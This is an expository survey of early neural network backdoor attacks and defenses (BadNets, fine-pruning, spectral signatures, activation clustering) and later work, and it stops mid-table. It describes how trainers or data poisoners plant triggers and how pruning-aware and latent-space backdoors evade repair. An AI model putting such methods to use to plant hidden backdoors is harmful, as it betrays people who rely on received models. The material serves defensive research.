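# The first neural network backdoor defenses and the user who receives an untrusted model, 2018–2019

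## The outsourced-training scenario of 2017 and what the user holds

A neural network backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that changes the model's output when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, but not otherwise. In 2017 researchers showed that anyone who trains a network, or supplies even a little of its training data, can plant a backdoor with hardly any loss of quality on ordinary inputs. Four well-known defenses followed between May 2018 and May 2019. Each assumes a user who has received something she does not trust and has certain means of checking it. The 2017 papers described two such users, who differ more than the papers' shared vocabulary suggests.

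The best-known example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a traffic sign detector that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign has a small yellow square, such as a Post-it note, on it.

### Classifiers and their backdoors

The detector contains a classifier, a function $F_\Theta$ that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into a list of probabilities, one for each class. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. A neural network computes this function in layers. Layer $i$ takes the numbers $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before it and computes

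$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where the weights $w_i$ and biases $b_i$ come out of training and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. The entries of $a_i$ are the activations of the layer's neurons. The vector of activations that an input produces in a late layer is its representation, and two of the early defenses work on representations rather than on the images themselves. All the weights and biases together form the parameters $\Theta$. The number of layers, their sizes and the choice of $\phi$ form the architecture, which someone has to fix before training begins.

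Training is a search for parameters that bring the model's outputs on labelled examples close to the labels. Nobody can carry out this search exactly for a network of useful size, so trainers rely on heuristics. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, the earliest of the four defenses, remark that even a benign trainer may therefore return parameters that are not optimal. The user has no correct weights to compare with the ones she received, so she has to judge the model by its behavior.

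In the stop sign case, the trigger is the yellow square, and the target label, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs, is "speed limit". Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. It was 90.0% for an honestly trained detector and 89.3% for the backdoored one. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor has its intended effect. It was 90.3% for stop signs with a yellow square, which the backdoored detector classified as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

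In another version of the attack, the backdoor could produce any wrong label rather than a single target label, and the detector classified only 1.3% of the triggered signs correctly. For such backdoors, Liu and colleagues compute the attack success rate as $1 - A_{\text{backdoor}}/A_{\text{clean}}$, the relative loss of accuracy on triggered inputs.

### The acceptance test

Training a large image network in 2017 could take weeks on many processors, and most people who wanted one did not own the machines. Gu and colleagues describe a user who hires a trainer instead. Their threat model, the statement of what each side knows and may do, runs as follows. The user decides on an architecture and sends its description to the trainer, who returns parameters $\Theta'$. She does not fully trust the trainer, so she has kept back a validation set $D_{valid}$ of labelled examples, and she accepts the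 model only if

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy and $a^*$ is a threshold. The threshold can come from her knowledge of the field, from a simpler model that she has trained in-house, or from her contract with the trainer.

The attacker trains the network, and may add examples, falsify labels, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or write the parameters by hand. The attacker cannot change the architecture, because the user would see any extra parts. This rules out the obvious backdoor, a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. The backdoor has to go into the weights of the network the user ordered, where it is not visibly separate from the rest. The attacker also has no access to the validation set.

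Keeping the validation set secret stops the attacker from fitting the model to it, but does not help the user find a backdoor, because the set contains only trigger-free images and the user does not know which trigger to add. Gu and colleagues tested backdoored models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made one model for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and in some cases it was lower. On triggered digits, the backdoor failed at most 0.09% of the time. To reject even the worst of these models, $a^*$ would have to be within 0.17 percentage points of the honest network's accuracy, and a threshold from a contract or a simpler model will rarely be that tight.

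Street signs were a harder case for the attacker, and average accuracy did not show all the damage. With the yellow square, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. With a picture of a bomb as the sticker, it fell to 76.3%, and average clean accuracy dropped to 87.1%. A user might well have become suspicious if she had compared each class's accuracy with that of an honestly trained detector, but she has no such detector. With a third sticker, a flower, average clean accuracy was slightly higher than the honestly trained detector's.

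The user is in a better position when it comes to data. In the formal threat model of *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues have the user send only the architecture and don't specify who holds the training data. Their introduction, however, describes cloud services to which customers upload a model together with their own training data. Liu and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *BadNets*, make this explicit in their threat model, where the user sends the training set with the architecture and keeps the validation set. On that reading, she may have all the clean training data and lack only the computing power to use it. A defense for her can therefore assume plenty of clean data but not much retraining, since she is paying someone else to do the training.

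### A model from a repository

*BadNets* also describes a user who downloads a trained model from an online repository, rather than ordering one, and adapts it to her own task. In this process, called transfer learning, she keeps the early layers, which respond to general features such as edges and shapes, and retrains the last few on her own data. In the experiment, a backdoored network for U.S. traffic signs was retrained for Swedish signs, and the backdoor survived in weakened form.

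| | Outsourced training | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The user chooses it | The uploader chose it; the user may replace the last layers |
| Original training data | Often her own | A public set, supposedly the one behind the model |
| Clean validation data | A held-out set that the attacker never sees | A public or held-out set for the old task, a private one for the new task |
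| Training she carries out | None | The last layers, on private data for the new task |
| What she lacks | Computing power and any view of the training | Any view of the original training, and often the means to repeat it |

In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues treat outsourced training as a special case of downloading a model, in which the model's original task is the same as the user's and she does no retraining. In both cases she is a model recipient, meaning that she gets a finished model from an untrusted party and did not control its training.

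The first version of the paper also surveys how such models reach their users. The Caffe Model Zoo, then one of the most popular repositories, listed 39 models. Twenty-two entries had no checksum, a short fingerprint that lets a user check whether a file has changed in transit. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. In the journal version, Gu and colleagues add that Keras, a widely used programming library, had a bug in its download function. They replaced a model's fingerprint with zeros and the model still loaded. Working checksums would only have helped against tampering in transit, because an uploader who planted the backdoor can publish a valid checksum for the backdoored file.

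### What may serve as a trigger

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues define a trigger very broadly, as a function $\mathcal{P}: \mathbb{R}^N \to \{0,1\}$ that assigns 1 to every input with some secret property and 0 to every other. The attacker wants the model to give every $x$ with $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ a label $l(x)$ that differs from the answer of an honestly trained model. Any yes-or-no property of the input qualifies, such as having a yellow square in one spot, a faint tint over the whole picture, or at least one of twenty unrelated stickers. The function $l$ may also send different inputs to different labels. In one of the digit experiments, the backdoored model labeled a triggered 3 as a 4, a triggered 4 as a 5 and so on, so that all ten classes were targets at once, and the backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered digits.

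The acceptance test also requires the property to be rare among ordinary inputs. If it were common, the backdoor would fire on validation images and could pull accuracy below $a^*$. For the digits, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they put the bright pixel is dark in every clean image. The scenario still sets no limit on the size, shape or number of triggers.

The experiments were much narrower than the definition. Their triggers were one pixel, a small pattern of pixels, and stickers about the size of a Post-it note, so a researcher who tested a new defense on these attacks would have tested it on small triggers. A defense can then come to depend on an added assumption, a condition on the backdoor that the defense needs but its stated threat model does not guarantee. For instance, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, takes its attacker from *BadNets* and then assumes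 that the trigger is reasonably small and that most labels are not targets. The digit attack with ten targets already breaks the condition on labels.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) observe in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that each defense usually works well only under a specific threat model. Some added assumptions are probably hard to avoid against an attacker with this much freedom, so making them is not in itself a mistake. But an attacker who knows the defense can pick a trigger that violates them.

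### When the user trains the model herself

In December 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues described an attack on a victim who trains the model in-house instead of outsourcing the training, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. The victim trains a face recognition system, say to control the doors of an office building, and the attacker is an insider who adds a few images to the training set. The attacker knows neither the architecture nor the rest of the data and doesn't interfere with the training process. Chen and colleagues thought the attacker in *BadNets*, who controls both the model and the data, was less realistic.

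The weaker attacker still succeeded. The victim's training data contained about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. When the attacker added five slight variations of one face, labeled as the target person, the system identified that face as the target every time. Another attack used a pair of glasses as the trigger, so that anyone wearing them would be identified as the target. With 57 added images, it succeeded around 90% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed close to the unpoisoned system's 97.83%. Those 57 images amount to a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, of about one in ten thousand. The lowest rate that Gu and colleagues report for handwritten digits is 10%.

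Chen and colleagues also used triggers that cover the whole image, blending either the cartoon figure Hello Kitty or random noise into the photograph. With the noise pattern and 115 added images, the attack success rate exceeded 97%, and the noise was hard to see in the training images. They considered these triggers of limited practical use because someone standing in front of a camera cannot alter the entire picture, so they turned to glasses. This limitation matters less where an attacker can submit image files directly. They published the whole-image trigger five months before the first of the four defenses appeared. A malicious trainer in the outsourced scenario can add the same images to the data.

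The user in this scenario runs the training herself, so she knows how it went. She also has the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, but does not know which ones they are. Chen and colleagues tried a simple filter that measures how far each image lies from the average image and discards the most distant 5%, but it removed none of the poisoned images. Still, she has the evidence, while a user who receives a trained model has nothing comparable.

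A data recipient gets training data that may be poisoned and trains the model herself. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) both assume an attacker who corrupts the data but does not train the model. One of the test cases for activation clustering is again a stop sign with a Post-it-like sticker, so the same picture has come to illustrate both poisoned data and outsourced training, which are quite different situations. Gu and colleagues make the difference explicit in the journal version of *BadNets*, where they object that spectral signatures requires access to both clean and backdoored inputs, which their own user does not have.

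Guo and colleagues call the two situations full control and partial control, according to how much of the training the attacker controls. Under full control the defender can examine only the finished model and the inputs she feeds it, while under partial control she can also inspect the training set. Liu and colleagues argue that assuming a weak attacker suits research on attacks, which aims to show how little an attacker needs, but that research on defenses should assume a strong one. Their argument has some merit, because a data recipient can always treat the model she has just trained as untrusted and apply a model recipient's defense to it, whereas a model recipient may never see the poisoned examples that a data recipient's defense relies on.

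Of the four early defenses, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse serve the user who receives a model, while spectral signatures and activation clustering serve the user who receives data. In the defenses for model recipients, the held-out validation set of *BadNets* became the clean dataset, a set of correctly labelled, trigger-free examples that the user trusts and uses to examine or repair the model.

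## Repairing a received model with fine-pruning, May 2018

A user cannot find a trigger she has never seen by testing a model on clean data, but she can use that data to change the model. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits. In their scenario, the user buys the model from a vendor who has also trained it to give every "4" printed in a computer font a label the vendor chose. The trigger is therefore the style of the whole image, not a mark on it. They built ten of these models, one for each target label. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time on average, and clean accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points lower than that of a model without the backdoor.

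Two of the three remedies change how inputs are handled and leave the model as it is. In one, the user trains ten decision trees, one per digit, and rejects any image that none of the trees accepts. This stopped 99.8% of the triggered images, but also 12.2% of the ordinary ones. In the other, an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary handwritten digits, reconstructs every image before it reaches the classifier. This made about 90% of the triggered images ineffective and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The third remedy was to continue training the model on correctly labelled digits. Training on 12,000 digits, a fifth as many as the vendor had used, reduced the attack success rate to 5.9%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points, both for this model and for the model without a backdoor.

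Chen and colleagues had less success with countermeasures for the data recipient. Counting the examples per label does not expose the poisoned ones, because the honest data already held far more photographs of some people than of others. They also tried having the victim train only the last layer of a face recognition network on the poisoned set, with the first 37 layers already trained on clean faces. With a single face as the trigger, five added images still gave the attacker a success rate of 100%. With the Hello Kitty pattern, the attacker needed 1,154 images to get above 90%, up from 230. With the noise pattern, however, the attacker needed only 11, down from 115.

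In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues at New York University mention both sets of experiments. They discount the first because handwritten digits are a poor stand-in for real vision tasks. They describe the second, not quite accurately, as including a failed attempt at limited retraining on held-out data; the victim actually retrained the last layer on the poisoned photographs. In May 2018, it was still unclear whether a little clean training could remove a backdoor from a realistic model.

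### Removing the neurons that clean inputs do not use

Liu and colleagues adopt the scenario of *BadNets* but add a second use for the validation set, besides the acceptance test. The user runs it through the network to find which neurons the ordinary task needs, then removes others.

The idea goes back to an observation by Gu and colleagues. A network that can learn a backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy must have had spare capacity, and in their experiments triggered inputs activated neurons that clean inputs did not. Liu and colleagues saw the same in a face model and a speech model. All their networks use the ReLU activation function, $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$, so a neuron's output is either positive or zero. They call a neuron active on an input if its output is positive and dormant if it is zero.

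The whole method has four steps:

1. Run the clean dataset $D_{valid}$ through the received network and record each neuron's average activation, $\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{|D_{valid}|}\sum_{x \in D_{valid}} a_j(x)$.
2. Remove ("prune") the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Continue in increasing order of $\bar{a}_j$ until clean accuracy drops below a threshold fixed in advance.
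4. Fine-tune what remains, which means training it a little further on clean data at a low learning rate.

In these convolutional networks, a convolutional layer slides small filters over the whole image, and "neuron" here means the entire output of one filter. Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers encode features more sparsely and that pruning there affects behavior more. Engineers already used pruning to reduce the computation networks need, and knew that a large share of the neurons can be removed without much harm.

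Steps 2 and 3 pass through roughly three phases. The user first prunes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes nothing. She then prunes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, which lowers the attack success rate but not clean accuracy. Finally she reaches neurons that clean inputs need, and she stops when clean accuracy begins to drop. She can measure only clean accuracy, which is flat through the first two phases, so she cannot tell when the backdoor disappears and has to keep pruning into the third.

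### Three attacks against pruning

Liu and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks to test this. The first is Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition, here with sunglasses as the trigger and poisoned images of 180 people. The second targets a model that recognizes spoken digits. A noise pattern in the recording makes the model answer with the next digit up, so all ten digits are target labels. The third targets the traffic sign detector, in the version where a Post-it note may lead to any wrong class.

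In all three cases, the attack success rate dropped sharply once the user had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. If she stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The procedure also takes little compute, because she only has to run the model, not train it.

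These results depend on the backdoor using different neurons from the clean behavior. Liu and colleagues then showed that a network can use the same neurons for both. In their pruning-aware attack, the trainer confines the clean and backdoor behavior to the same small part of the layer. The user still receives the full architecture she ordered, but most of the layer's neurons are decoys that have no role in the backdoor. Because the decoys are dormant on clean inputs, she prunes them first. In the face model, about 84% of the layer's neurons were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs.

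The attack defeats pruning by violating the assumption that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs. For faces, attack success fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. For speech, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55%, instead of 4%. For traffic signs, attack success stayed high throughout. The attacker loses little, since before any defense only the traffic sign attack became weaker, with its success falling from 99% to 90%. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor does not need dormant neurons. It could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or through how strongly a neuron fires rather than whether it fires.

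### Why the user needs both steps

Fine-tuning requires more of the user than pruning does. She must know how to train a network and have some hardware, though much less than full training takes. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the network behind the speech model, finished within an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

On its own, fine-tuning has a blind spot. Consider a neuron $a_j = \max(0,\, w_j \cdot a_{\text{prev}} + b_j)$, where $a_{\text{prev}}$ is the output of the layer before. Training changes $w_j$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which by the chain rule is

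$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j}\;\mathbb{1}[\,w_j \cdot a_{\text{prev}} + b_j > 0\,]\;a_{\text{prev}}.$$

The middle factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is dormant. If the neuron is dormant on every clean example, the gradient is always zero and $w_j$ does not change. The weights leading out of the neuron do not change either, because their gradient contains the factor $a_j = 0$. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the neuron exactly as the attacker set it, unless changes in earlier layers make it active on clean examples.

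Fine-pruning closes this gap by pruning the network and then fine-tuning it. Pruning removes the dormant neurons that carry an ordinary backdoor, and fine-tuning recovers the lost accuracy. In the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only decoys, but the neurons that carry the backdoor are active on clean inputs, so fine-tuning can change them. Liu and colleagues measured all the combinations. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

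| Model and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

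Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised accuracy for traffic signs. The traffic sign attack still had success rates of 29% and 37% after fine-pruning, but any wrong answer counts as a success for that attack, which makes it easier for the attacker to succeed.

Two of the figures do not fit the explanation very well. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor completely, although Liu and colleagues show dormant backdoor neurons most clearly in the face model. Fine-tuning alone also left the pruning-aware speech backdoor with a 52% success rate, although that backdoor sits in neurons that clean data activates. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attack. That is true for faces and roughly true for traffic signs, but not for speech.

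To decide between the two repairs, Liu and colleagues treat the situation as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The user's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate. For the speech model this gives:

| | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

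The user does better with fine-pruning whichever attack she faces. An attacker who expects her to use it will pick the ordinary attack, which limits her payoff to 0.968 instead of 0.986, and then neither side can gain by switching. The same calculation favors fine-pruning for traffic signs (0.585 against −0.064 under the ordinary attack), while for faces the two repairs are within 0.001 of each other. But the game includes only two attacks, and neither is a response to fine-pruning itself.

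### What fine-pruning assumes

For fine-pruning to work, each neuron that matters to the backdoor has to meet one of two conditions. Either it is dormant or nearly dormant on clean inputs, so that pruning removes it before clean accuracy suffers, or it is active on clean inputs and fine-tuning changes it enough to break the backdoor. A neuron can meet neither condition if it is active but fine-tuning leaves the backdoor intact. The gradient argument shows only that fine-tuning can change an active neuron, not that the change will weaken the backdoor. If the weights already suit the clean data, the gradient will be small, and the loss on clean data doesn't penalize what the neuron does when a trigger is present.

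Both conditions are added assumptions, because the stated threat model lets the attacker choose any weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning is just more training from a starting point the attacker has picked. If there is a local minimum of the clean loss nearby, where no small step improves performance on clean data, and the backdoor still works there, then fine-tuning will settle in it and the backdoor will survive. They have no guarantee that an attacker cannot find such a starting point. A stronger version of the defense could add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise is certain to erase the backdoor, since in the limit the user is training from scratch, but she hired a trainer to avoid doing that. Liu and colleagues leave open how much noise she would need.

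Fine-pruning assumes nothing about the trigger, including its size and shape, or about the number of target labels. Veldanda and Garg later compared fine-pruning with Neural Cleanse on more varied triggers. Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning only on convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and they do not claim that it works on other kinds of network.

Fine-pruning also doesn't show whether a model had a backdoor. Wang and colleagues object that it assumes the model is infected. The drawbacks in the table are small enough that a user could reasonably fine-prune every model she receives, but she won't know whether it worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires a trigger.

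### Fine-tuning after 2018

The first problem appeared when Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a classifier of 43 German traffic signs. The model's performance dropped rapidly, though they give no figure. Presumably the network had few neurons to spare, so the third phase of pruning began early. The user would then have to choose between stopping before she had removed the backdoor and ending up with a poor classifier.

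Wang and colleagues also tested fine-tuning by itself, with one pass over clean images, usually a tenth of the training set. In four models with *BadNets*-style backdoors, attack success stayed between 93.3% and 95.7%. In two models backdoored with the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger around particular neurons of an already trained network, fine-tuning cut attack success to 10.9% and 0%. They suggest that the Trojan Attack depends on a few neurons, which a little clean training can reset, while *BadNets* training changes all the layers and is harder to undo.

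One of the four *BadNets* models had the same architecture as the face model in *Fine-Pruning* and recognized the same number of people from the same collection. Fine-tuning completely removed the sunglasses backdoor from the *Fine-Pruning* model, but after fine-tuning the *BadNets* model, a small white square still triggered its backdoor with a success rate of 95.1%. The length of training probably explains part of the gap, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned until the network stopped improving. The triggers also differed. The claim that fine-tuning removes backdoors is therefore of little use to a user who doesn't know how long to train or which backdoors it works against.

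Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) identified another factor, the poisoning rate, in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, at rates from 0.5% to 20%. Fine-tuning on clean data worked well at rates of 10% and above but failed at low rates. With *BadNets*-style triggers in 1% of the training images, attack success was 100% before fine-tuning and 99.83% after it. Across eight low-rate cases, average attack success fell only from 89.9% to 74.4%.

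Min and colleagues attribute the failure of fine-tuning to how the model represents triggered images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, these images form a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups are mixed together, and fine-tuning does not separate them. The model can then keep its clean behavior only by changing very little, so it keeps the backdoor too. *Fine-Pruning* gives nearly the opposite explanation, that fine-tuning fails because the backdoor is too separate from the clean task, in neurons that clean data never activates. Both explanations may be right, but about different models.

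To test the idea, they forced the representations to move. They replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, froze them, and trained the rest of the network to fit. Average attack success in the eight cases fell to 15.1%, at a cost of 2.9 points of clean accuracy. When they let the random last layer train along with the rest, it fell only to 52.6%. Their final method, feature shift tuning, also starts from a random last layer but steers it away from the attacker's. If $\phi(\theta; x)$ is the representation of input $x$, $w$ the new last-layer weights and $w^{ori}$ the ones in the received model, it solves

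$$\min_{\theta,\, w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(w; \phi(\theta; x)),\, y)\big] + \alpha \langle w, w^{ori}\rangle \quad \text{with } \|w\|_2 = \|w^{ori}\|_2.$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean data. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, grows when the new last layer points in the same direction as the old one. The earlier layers have to produce different representations for the model to classify correctly with a different last layer. Across 19 attack settings on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%.

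Poisoning rate cannot fully explain the results either. In *Fine-Pruning*'s traffic sign attack, every training image had a triggered copy, and fine-tuning still left 92% attack success. Wang and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 20% of their data and got similar failures. Low rates are still the case that matters for the model recipient, because the trainer sets the rate and Chen and colleagues had already made an attack work with one poisoned image in ten thousand.

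Feature shift tuning's good results cover only attackers who poison the data, which Min and colleagues chose to study because they consider this more realistic. None of these attackers chooses the model's weights, so the experiments don't test whether the repair works when an attacker has chosen the weights it starts from. One attack deliberately makes the representations of poisoned and clean examples hard to separate, and tuning reduced its success rate from 83% to 1.4%. But its inventors designed it to evade methods that detect poisoned examples by their representations, not to withstand this repair.

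### Backdoors in neurons that clean inputs use

The pruning-aware attack showed that a trainer can deliberately put clean and backdoor behavior on the same neurons. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) found the same sharing in backdoors that were not designed to evade pruning. They removed filters one at a time from models with six kinds of backdoor, including the original *BadNets* kind. For each filter, they measured how much its removal raised the loss on clean images and the loss on triggered images, with the latter computed against the target label. Removing many of the filters raised both losses, which would not happen if the backdoor neurons were separate. Li and colleagues call these hybrid filters. Removing them damages the classifier, but keeping them may leave the backdoor in place.

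Later pruning methods therefore replaced dormancy with other signs. Li and colleagues describe one that removes the neurons that react most to small hostile changes in their weights, another that removes those most sensitive to changes in the input, and a third that first makes the model unlearn its clean task to see which neurons the backdoor relies on. Their own method looks for filters whose weights are large relative to their contribution to clean accuracy. Each method still assumes that backdoor neurons show the sign it looks for. Min and colleagues tested the method based on hostile weight changes in the same 19 settings. It reduced the average attack success rate to 7.9%, but in one setting the rate was still 98%.

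In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that fine-pruning was one of the three methods researchers most often used for comparison. They did not rerun fine-pruning, but they reran several later repairs, with discouraging results on large models. After repair with NAD, which uses distillation, convolutional networks for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had a clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s and an attack success rate of about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and over a million images, clean accuracy collapsed. Abad and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, so some could probably do better with tuning, but a user who has no trigger to test with can only tune for clean accuracy. Many defenses also lowered the clean accuracy of models that had no backdoor, which counts against repairing every model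 as a precaution.

They also found that only about 58% of the defenses had been tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and designs around it. *Fine-Pruning* included such a test, unlike many later defenses, although its adaptive attack targeted only the first half of the method.

Newer attacks have since defeated both pruning and fine-tuning. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) introduces a backdoor that the attacker can later delete. Against this backdoor, fine-pruning could not lower attack success while keeping clean accuracy high, either on CIFAR-10 or on a ten-class selection from ImageNet. This is what one would expect if the backdoor and the clean task share neurons.

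In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) return to the outsourced-training scenario and use the trainer's freedom to edit weights. Any network that can tell two classes apart has some direction in its representations that separates them. Their attack strengthens such a direction so that a suitable trigger pushes inputs from one class into the other. The resulting network differs from the honestly trained one only in the weights of its output layer, and it has the architecture the user ordered. The attack violates the dormancy assumption because the backdoor uses a direction that clean inputs need. Fine-tuning on clean data is also unlikely to remove that direction, which makes this a plausible example of the starting point that *Fine-Pruning* could not rule out. Eggen and colleagues tested fine-pruning, adding noise to the weights, and three other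 defenses on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. None of the defenses disabled the backdoor without making the model unusable.

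## Cleaning received data with spectral signatures and activation clustering, November 2018

Fine-pruning repairs a model without looking for the poisoned examples behind it, because its user never sees them. Two methods of November 2018, spectral signatures by Tran and colleagues and activation clustering by Chen and colleagues, leave this outsourced-training scenario and serve the data recipient, who trains the model herself on data that an attacker may have altered. She holds the poisoned examples, so she can try to work out which ones they are and train again without them. (This Chen is Bryant Chen of IBM Research. The face recognition attack of 2017 came from a different group, whose first author has the same surname.)

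The two groups assume slightly different attackers. Tran and colleagues' attacker can see the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm. Chen and colleagues describe a dishonest data curator, a crowdsourcing worker or another compromised source, who can change some of the examples and their labels but not the training process or the finished model. They don't specify how much this attacker knows about the network.

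Neither method needs a clean dataset. Chen and colleagues present this as their advance over fine-pruning, arguing that checking data by hand is too expensive in most real settings. They also object that fine-pruning lowers the model's accuracy, but this is a weaker point because the loss in fine-pruning's own tests was very small. They describe their method as the first to detect this kind of poison without trusted data, but spectral signatures does the same and appeared in the same month, and neither paper cites the other.

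### Scoring examples by their spectral signature

Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on some pictures of planes and adds them to the training set as birds. The class "bird" now contains a large group of real birds and a small group of planes. For the network, the trigger is strong evidence that a picture belongs to this class, so training should amplify the trigger's signal. In a late layer, the planes then lie off to one side of the birds. This leaves a trace in the covariance of the representations, which records how much they vary in each direction, and Tran and colleagues call the trace a spectral signature. Their method uses it as follows:

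1. Train a network on the whole received training set.
2. For each class, compute the representation $\mathcal{R}(x_i)$ of each of its $n$ training examples, and subtract the class average $\widehat{\mathcal{R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathcal{R}(x_i)$.
3. Make these centered vectors the rows of a matrix $M$ and find its top right singular vector $v$, the direction in which the class varies most.
4. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((\mathcal{R}(x_i) - \widehat{\mathcal{R}}) \cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along $v$.
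5. Remove the $1.5\,\varepsilon$ examples with the highest scores, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.
6. Train a new network, from a random start, on the examples that remain.

The user does not know the target label, so she does this for every class and discards many clean images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. With a bound of 250 poisoned images, the procedure removes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

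The same calculation does not work on raw pixels, because ordinary pictures of birds differ from each other too much for a small trigger to stand out. Simpler measurements of the representations do not reliably separate poisoned examples from clean ones either. For example, the representations of poisoned examples tend to differ in length from those of clean ones, but the two ranges overlap heavily.

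### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Treat the clean examples' representations as draws from a distribution $D$ with mean $\mu_D$, and the poisoned examples' as draws from a distribution $W$ with mean $\mu_W$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a share, not a count, so the class as a whole follows the mixture $F = (1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon W$. Assume that $\varepsilon$ is below one half and that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Their Lemma 3.1 then states that

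$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough for separation. Separation means that there is some cutoff $t$ for the distance from the overall mean along $v$. Less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie beyond the cutoff, and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones lie within it.

The proof starts from how much the mixture varies in each direction. With $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$, its variance along a unit vector $u$ is

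$$\operatorname{Var}_F(u) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(u \cdot \Delta)^2 + \varepsilon \operatorname{Var}_W(u) + (1-\varepsilon)\operatorname{Var}_D(u).$$

The variances within the two groups together contribute at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The term with $\Delta$, which comes from the gap between the groups, adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the line joining the two means and nothing at right angles to it. If the gap is large enough, this extra variance pulls the top direction $v$ toward that line. Under the lemma's condition, at least two thirds of the squared distance between the means lies along $v$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $\sigma^2/s^2$ of either group lies farther than $s$ from its own mean, so most examples stay on their own side of the cutoff.

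With $\sigma = 1$, the condition gives these distances:

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$ |
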